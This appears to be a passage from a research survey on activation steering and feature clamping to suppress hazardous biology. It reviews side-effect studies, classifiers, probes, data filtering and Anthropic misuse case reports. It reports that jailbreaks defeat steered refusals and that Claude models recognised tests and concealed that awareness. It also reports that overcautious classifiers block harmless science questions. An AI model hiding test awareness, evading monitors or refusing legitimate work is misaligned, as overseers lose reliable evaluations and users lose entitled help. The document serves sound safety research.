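Anthropic's main conclusion was that the texts on which a feature is active don't reliably show what steering it will do. An SAE's structure helps explain why. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the feature's label describes those texts. Steering moves the activation along the feature's decoder direction, and the effect depends on how later layers use that direction. The SAE's training doesn't require this effect to match the label.

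A feature's label may also name the right subject without showing how steering will change the model's behaviour. Turning up "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias on the test. The researchers suggest that the model began to overemphasise gender and that the test counted this as bias. Similarly, a developer who turns down a feature labelled "viral infections" can't tell from the label whether the model will avoid the subject, get it wrong or write nonsense.

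Anthropic's researchers steered every token, including those in the user's question, which probably made these side effects more widespread. A gender feature could affect answers about age even if it was never active on them. Farrell's clamp can't cause side effects in this way, but Muhamed's gated clamp can once it triggers.

### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. In 2026, Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, divided this requirement into three parts:

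- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps those related behaviours even when someone tries to break them, for instance with a jailbreak.

They reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included some test of general specificity, two tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

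In their own experiment, they steered four small chat models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and checked whether the models stayed safe on harmful ones. To test robustness, they put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results for partial orthogonalisation, which is meant to protect genuine refusals by removing any part of the steering direction that overlaps with them. All figures are percentages, and a higher safety score means less harmful replies.

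| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 93 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 91 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 96 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 72 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

Steering made replies to ordinary harmful requests slightly safer in three of the four models, but it made all four less safe against jailbreaks. A developer who had tested only general knowledge and ordinary harmful requests would have concluded that the steering was harmless.

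Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason. Adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moved its activations close to those of harmless requests. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests can therefore also make it more willing to answer harmful ones with a jailbreak.

For a model with a biology clamp, general specificity would cover subjects such as history and mathematics. Control specificity would cover textbook virology and refusals on other dangerous subjects, since the earlier experiment with an "infectious disease" feature suggests that topic features can help trigger refusals. Robust specificity would mean that those refusals also withstand jailbreaks. Farrell's and Muhamed's groups tested accuracy on unrelated subjects, which measures only general specificity. Goyal and Daumé left out SAE features because earlier comparisons had found them less effective, so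 it is unclear whether clamps weaken resistance to jailbreaks.

### Steering one safety behaviour disturbs others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for side effects across 17 datasets, including tests of flattery, political views, moral judgement and reasoning. They used five steering methods on three chat models, either to make the models comply with harmful requests or to reduce hallucination (invented or unsupported claims) or bias. They measured the total disturbance as

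$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets that the steering was not meant to affect. Squaring the changes means that gains and losses both count as disturbance.

$E$ can be low even when steering causes a large loss on one dataset. If one of 16 datasets lost 40 points and the others didn't change, $E$ would be only 10. In the experiments, average disturbance to reasoning stayed below 2 per cent, but the worst losses on social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, reached 76 per cent. The direction of side effects was also hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning.

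Siu's group compared methods by dividing the improvement in the target behaviour by $E$. Since $E$ can't be negative, a negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse, although they interpret it as side effects outweighing the improvement. The ratio was negative in 9 of the 44 combinations of method, model and target for which they give one.

A gate that turned on steering only for relevant prompts reduced the side effects in most cases but didn't eliminate them. Even with the gate, steering Llama-3.1-8B against one kind of hallucination made it more explicitly biased and more willing to answer harmful requests. The gate worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions the researchers used to set its threshold.

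*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, suggests that steering normally has side effects. The researchers steered three models on each of 67 behaviours at five strengths and had the models reply to 96 prompts. A judge model then scored every reply on all 67 behaviours. The study used about 128,000 replies per model.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 pairs for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007. A single pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variation, with steering tending to make replies either longer and more explanatory or shorter and blunter, whatever its purpose. A model with a biology clamp could therefore give a correct but much less helpful answer about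 a vaccine.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

To predict which of thousands of features are safe to steer, developers commonly check the angle between two steering directions, assuming that similar directions have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that the angle explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. The angle is the same whichever direction is steered, but the side effects can differ in sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A small overlap with the refusal direction also didn't show that steering was safe.

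Their own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. They learn a matrix $W$ that predicts how an activation at the steered layer will appear a few layers later, and a probe $\mathbf{r}_j$ that detects behaviour $j$ there. The predicted effect of steering along $\mathbf{v}_i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W\mathbf{v}_i)\cdot\mathbf{r}_j .$$

The method got the direction right for 68 to 78 per cent of the effects in the top 10 per cent by predicted size. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50 to 58 per cent. This accuracy is useful for deciding what to test, but too low to replace testing. The method was also worse at finding the largest side effects than listing the behaviours that steering disturbs most on average.

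The closest work on SAE features is *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, June 2026). Duan added 300 features, one at a time, in each of four models and measured their stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the model's predictions in the same direction across contexts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the model's predictions.

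Duan then tried to predict both from properties of the features available without steering, such as how tightly other features' directions cluster around theirs. In Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to be clean had 26 per cent less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy, and in GPT-2 Small they had 13 per cent less. In Gemma-2-2B, the base of many of the biology experiments, the difference was only 4 per cent, and the method didn't pick out features that were more stable. The best predictor also differed between models, so a developer would have to fit the method to each one.

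Duan's theoretical argument assumes steering so weak that its effects grow in proportion to its strength. The main experiments added a feature at a strength of 1, while the biology experiments clamped features to values as low as −500, where that assumption is unlikely to hold. Changes in later features also don't necessarily change what the model can do. An intervention could disturb many features and leave every answer correct, or disturb a few important ones and cause errors.

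In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predict how strongly a feature must be steered to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, features with many close neighbours tended to need weaker steering, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, pushing by $\alpha$ along one also pushes by $\alpha c$ along the other, so neighbours that also promote refusal add to the effect.

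The same neighbours could cause side effects. In GPT-2 Small, Duan found more collateral spread from features in crowded areas, so the features that are easiest to steer may also be among those with the most side effects. Khan and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for later work, and they haven't tested suppression. Their procedure can also hide damage. At layer 20, they removed about 24 per cent of the results because the text was degenerate. Excluding these results makes sense for measuring refusals, but a user would have received those replies.

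There is no simple rule for choosing a layer either. When Hatua and colleagues suppressed information about invented authors, selectivity varied substantially from layer to layer, with no pattern that held across their four models.

### Training that reduces side effects

Other researchers try to remove side effects from the steering itself. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, a July paper, start with an existing steering vector $\mathbf{v}_A$ and search for a replacement $\mathbf{v}$ of the same length. For a vector that makes a model refuse, the search minimises

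$$\lVert \mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{v}}(x_A) - \mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{v}_A}(x_A)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{z}_{\mathbf{v}}(x_B) - \mathbf{z}_{0}(x_B)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_A$ is a harmful prompt and $x_B$ a harmless one, $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation at a later layer under the steering shown by its subscript (0 means none), and $\lambda$ balances the two goals. The new vector should act like the old one on harmful prompts and like no steering at all on harmless ones. The results, in per cent, were these:

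| Model | Steering | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 56.29 | 32.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | original refusal vector | 38.36 | 14.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OPIUM | 61.32 | 27.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 43.71 | 25.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | original refusal vector | 38.99 | 15.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 41.01 | 20.31 |

On Qwen, OPIUM removed all the added over-refusal but also 73 per cent of the safety gain. On Llama, it recovered 43 per cent of the lost answers but removed half of the safety gain. A weaker version of the original vector might have produced a similar trade-off, so a fair comparison would need to test each at several strengths.

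*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) describes Supervised Transcoder Replacement, which changes the part of the model that receives the steering. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to imitate one part of a layer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. The researchers replace that part with a transcoder and train it for three goals at once: steering should produce the intended behaviour, replies to a protected set of prompts should stay the same under steering, and the model should behave normally when steering is off. They then freeze the transcoder and fit an ordinary steering vector to its features.

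They tested the method by making models more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction or modification. They wanted to prevent this from also making the models comply with harmful requests. These are the results, in percentages, for a steering method with no built-in protection, on harmful requests from three datasets not used in training.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Steering the original model | Steering with the transcoder | Corrigibility, original → transcoder |
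|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.44 | 42.46 | 14.42 | 79.74 → 79.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.16 | 20.37 | 15.36 | 74.10 → 84.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.92 | 34.97 | 12.91 | 82.02 → 84.13 |

This is strong evidence that training can prevent a known side effect. However, some of the apparent improvement in corrigibility came from replacing part of the model with a transcoder. In Gemma-3-12B, this replacement raised the corrigibility score from 73.15 to 78.19 before any steering.

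Both methods protect only what the developer thinks to include. The unseen datasets in the STR experiment consist of harmful requests, like the protected set, so they don't test whether training prevented other kinds of damage. A developer suppressing hazardous biology would need to protect ordinary biology explicitly, and CRISP's results suggest that this can work when the suppression is built into the model's weights. Aravindan and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the target and the side effect are closely related in meaning, as dangerous and ordinary virology are.

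### The cost to legitimate biology

Clamping biology features is most likely to harm students, nurses, vaccine researchers and people with questions about their own health, but the main clamping experiments hardly measured this harm. Farrell and colleagues left biology out of their side-effect test, so it couldn't detect damage there. The test was also short, with 97 questions for gemma-2b-it and 300 for gemma-2-2b-it after they removed those the model didn't reliably answer correctly.

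The 97 questions are a small sample, even for the unrelated subjects they covered. A clamp that made 3 per cent of such answers wrong would still have about a 5 per cent chance of leaving all 97 correct.

In 2024, Anthropic had most of what it needed to test whether steering the bioweapons feature reduces biomedical accuracy. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contained that feature and seven related ones, and the researchers ran PubMedQA on the steered model. They found that steering features for gender or politics can leave biomedical accuracy intact, but they didn't answer the question for bioweapons because none of the 29 features they steered was about biology.

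A fair test would measure accuracy separately for subjects grouped by how closely they relate to the hazard. The closest group would include virology, immunology and microbiology, followed by medicine, vaccines, infection control, food safety and public health, then general biology, and finally unrelated subjects as a control. An average over all of them could hide a severe loss in virology, as it did in Li's tests of RMU. To rule out a loss of more than 1 per cent in one subject with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher would need about 300 questions that the model reliably answered correctly before steering, and no errors on any of them afterwards.

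The test should also record whether the clamp was active on each question. If it was active and the answer was still right, the clamp is harmless there. If the answer was wrong, the developer could raise the threshold or change the features. Without that record, the developer can't easily tell false alarms from other damage, and the two need different remedies.

The test should include questions worded as users might ask them, as well as exam questions. For example, a nurse might ask how long to isolate a patient with measles, and a parent might describe a child's rash over several paragraphs. Researchers should also compare methods at settings that suppress hazardous content equally, because almost any clamp looks harmless if it is weak enough. The comparison should include a fixed refusal triggered by the same gate.

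### What multiple-choice tests miss

Most of these measurements count how often a model answers multiple-choice questions correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests capture only a narrow part of performance, and suggests having people compare the steered model's replies instead.

Scoring multiple-choice questions by the model's most probable letter can hide a large loss of confidence. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 97 per cent, and steering reduces this to 40 per cent, with 20 per cent for each of the other three options. The right letter is still the most probable, so the score doesn't change. But if the model sampled its answers from those probabilities, it would be wrong 60 per cent of the time. Sampling several answers to each question, as Anthropic's researchers did, would reveal this loss.

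Longer answers also give a steered model more chances to make an error. Choosing a letter in a multiple-choice test takes one token, while a written explanation may take 300. If steering gave each token an independent 0.2 per cent chance of a serious error, it would affect only one multiple-choice answer in 500, but 45 per cent of 300-token explanations would contain at least one error. Multiple-choice options also supply technical terms that a model has to produce itself when it writes an explanation.

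The appendix by Durmus includes an example of a change that MMLU wouldn't detect. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender-bias feature set to 5, within the range where MMLU accuracy held, it gave one ending with "she" and a short explanation of why people often use that pronoun for nurses. At 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence. One example can't show how common such changes are, but it shows that steering can change a model's writing even at strengths where MMLU accuracy holds.

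Siu and colleagues found that reasoning stayed stable while social behaviour did not, but this difference may also be partly due to the type of test. They measured reasoning with multiple-choice questions and social behaviour with written replies. The format can't explain the whole difference, though, because political views and moral judgement also shifted, and the model chose between fixed answers in those tests.

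Multiple-choice tests can detect some kinds of damage. O'Brien's group saw large losses on MMLU when they raised a refusal feature. The steered model chose option C more often, but that wasn't the only cause, because it also did worse on written mathematics problems. If the main effect of steering is to make a model choose one letter more often, though, a multiple-choice score could exaggerate the damage to its knowledge.

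Grading written answers also has problems. The keyword search Khan and colleagues used to count refusals found only 57.5 per cent of those a separate judge identified, because it missed polite refusals without the usual phrases. In the study by Ong and colleagues, two judge models agreed closely with each other, but human raters reproduced the main judge's ordering for only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. Fluent but wrong answers about medicine or vaccines could fool a judge model, so at least some of the grading would need to be done by people who know the subject and can't see which replies came from the steered model.

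## What is known from deployed models

Anthropic guards Claude Fable 5, a public model it released in June 2026, against biological misuse without clamping features. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Because Fable 5 is open to everyone, classifiers check its conversations for dangerous biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), explains that if a classifier flags a conversation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over and the user can see the switch.

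Anthropic made its safeguards stricter because it could no longer rule out that its models would help skilled people with dangerous research. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company writes that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to do this, so it designed their safeguards mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. In the safety report for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

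### Refusals, classifiers and monitoring

Refusal training is the usual first safeguard. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of bioweapons requests. Such figures depend on how hard the test requests are. Some developers also add classifiers that check the prompt, the reply or both.

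Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that get past its biological weapons classifiers. It also built an automated system to find them, aiming to match all the outside participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company reached this goal in October. Clamps on biology features have not undergone comparable testing.

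Classifiers also flag harmless questions. Anthropic said at launch that it had deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes react to benign requests. Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. In a small test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Richter asked 73 harmless science questions, and three were blocked. All three were about storing protein samples or growing bacteria, so the rate for biology questions must have been higher than the overall 4 per cent.

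Such mistakes do less harm when the system falls back on a weaker model. A student whose question triggers the classifier still gets a readable answer and knows why it came from another model, whereas the clamps that Khoriaty's group tested produced gibberish. None of the clamping experiments compared clamping with this fallback.

Other safeguards check for misuse after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, Claude receives a short added instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment includes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, a one-sentence explanation, and a priority score for human review.

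On Fable 5, the method caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. Because the method was measured against another classifier, these figures don't count misuse that both missed. At a 1 per cent rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, too many for people to read closely. Reviewers can use the priority score to start with the worst cases, and can then ban an account instead of blocking a single answer.

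### Steering in a public product

There seems to be no public report of a developer turning down biology features in a product. The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic's 2026 publications: its launch post and safety reports for the Fable and Mythos models, its research on safeguards, and its September threat report. OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI may have described something different in their product documents. A company could also use steering without announcing it.

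The closest known case concerns AI development. When Fable 5 came out, its safety report stated that Anthropic would make the model less effective at helping to build highly capable AI. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Behold Mythos!* reported that the possible methods included "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic would not tell users. Mowshowitz writes that, after strong criticism, Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within 48 hours, and that such requests now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as biology questions do. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions the earlier version of these safeguards in an entry dated two days after the launch.

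A steering vector can be any direction in a model's activations, so this case doesn't show that Anthropic used SAE features. How much it relied on steering, if at all, is also unclear from the wording. The objection to secrecy would apply at least as strongly to biology, because a nurse or vaccine researcher could unknowingly act on a degraded answer.

Developers use steering to test models before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Side effects matter less in testing because nobody relies on the steered answers and researchers can compare them with the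 unsteered ones.

### Reading features instead of changing them

A direction in a model's activations can serve as a detector as well as a control. To read it, a probe computes a score from the activation $\mathbf{x}$,

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b ,$$

and, unlike steering, leaves the activation alone. A mistaken score does no harm until a person or another program acts on it, and there is time to check it first. A mistaken clamp changes the answer at once.

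In the earlier example, the gate flagged about 5,000 harmless prompts, and a clamp would damage the answers to all of them. If the gate instead sent those prompts to a slower, more accurate classifier that cleared 98 per cent of them, about 100 would still be flagged.

However, reading doesn't help with prompts that a detector misses, and a review after the user has seen the reply is too late to block it. For the most dangerous requests, a company still needs a safeguard that acts before then.

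Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) provides the best evidence that reading activations can help stop models discussing dangerous topics. The researchers combined linear probes on the model's activations with a small separate classifier and tested the system on exchanges related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It resisted attacks better than the small classifier alone and needed about a hundredth of the computing power. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. They also add protection because a probe and a separate classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do.

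The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1 per cent of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Muhamed's gate was designed to flag 5 per cent of harmless texts, fifty times the rate, although the two rates come from different kinds of text.

These probes were trained on labelled examples, and neurons already in a model may not do as well. Shone and Dunlap chose individual neurons in open models by what activated them and what they contributed to the output, without training a detector. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They might be most useful for a new hazard that nobody has collected examples of yet.

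SAE features are harder to use on long conversations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson write that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. They averaged the activations over each message and trained an SAE on the averages, using the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge model chose the resulting features as the better full description of the message 77 per cent of the time. But they were worse for picking out one message among ten, with an accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary features. Averaged features might therefore show that a long message is about virology but omit the one sentence that makes it dangerous.

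A newer approach describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but doesn't directly require them to be true. A reviewer can compare a false description with the conversation, but an automatic clamp based on it would act without that check.

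Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is mainly interested in misbehaviour by the model itself, especially misbehaviour that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, rather than in users who ask about pathogens. Even so, the team's priorities suggest that in the near term, interpretability in products will be used to find problems, and other systems or people will decide what to do about them.

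### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data. This is attractive for models that people can download, because users can't leave it out as they could a clamp or classifier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that developers of production language models widely use filtering. The makers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, also excluded many viruses or viral proteins.

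Maiwald's group, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. The group trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and checked their predictions of mutation effects against other researchers' laboratory measurements.

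Without filtering, the correlation between predictions and measurements on viral proteins was 0.196 higher for the largest model than for the smallest, but with filtering it was only 0.071 higher. On other proteins the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit of scale on viral proteins, as intended, and almost none of it on other proteins.

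The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer worried about a dangerous flu strain would have gained almost nothing on this test by removing every protein labelled as viral. The model may have learned enough from other proteins to make up for the missing ones.

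The group then restored the filtered models' lost performance at every size by training them further on the excluded proteins. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 graphics processor and cost \$47 to \$79. This requires the missing data, but the training set came from a public database. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the AI Security Institute calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

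Results for ordinary language models are similar. Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment on a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters, in which recovery took up to 10,000 training steps. They estimate that this would cost less than \$100. Filtering is considerably more durable than refusal training and unlearning, which can fail after a few hundred steps, but almost anyone could still afford to undo it.

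Filtering also requires training the model from the start, whereas a company can add a clamp to a finished model. Maiwald's group mention a related technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can remove that part before release, so one training run yields a full model for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else.

### Five cases of dangerous and legitimate biology

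Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes five groups or individuals who used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't allege that any of them intended harm.

| Research | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus | vaccines and treatments | a more harmful virus | classifier blocked the requests |
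| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | early warning of pandemic strains | creation of such a strain | researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune-evasion genes in the virus family that includes smallpox | weakened viruses | preserved or strengthened viruses | Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application |
| A catalogue of venom molecules | painkillers and antidepressants | paralysing agents | work went largely unimpeded |
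| Redesign of toxins | medical treatments | new toxic agents | work went largely unimpeded |

A clamp on virology features would probably affect the first three cases, but also much vaccine research. It might miss the last two, which mostly concern toxins. Clamping toxin features as well would affect more harmless work, since botulinum toxin, for example, is both a former bioweapon candidate and a migraine treatment.

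The third case is the hardest to handle with any switch that acts on a topic. A researcher who learns which gene disables an immune defence could use that to decide what to delete from a virus or what to keep. Researchers with either aim could ask the same question in the same words, which would activate the same features. Anthropic's classifiers let the application through because the project was explicitly about weakening the virus. In the last two cases, the classifiers let the work through because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and this research involved new compounds.

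Anthropic's assessment depended partly on information other than the science. The chikungunya application described civilian researchers, but they planned to work at a military institute, which was one reason Anthropic investigated even though its classifier had blocked the requests. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer later set it up to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, so suppressing a topic in one model does little to stop someone who can switch to another.

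Account bans didn't last either, as the platform's operator regained access within days. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it withholds the names of the institutions, so outsiders can't check its judgement. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even for these institutions, blocking by topic would mostly have stopped legitimate work.

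Anthropic concludes that companies should filter the most dangerous content for everyone and offer advanced biology only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. Feature steering could fit this scheme because a company can turn it off for an approved laboratory, but a company can do the same with a classifier.
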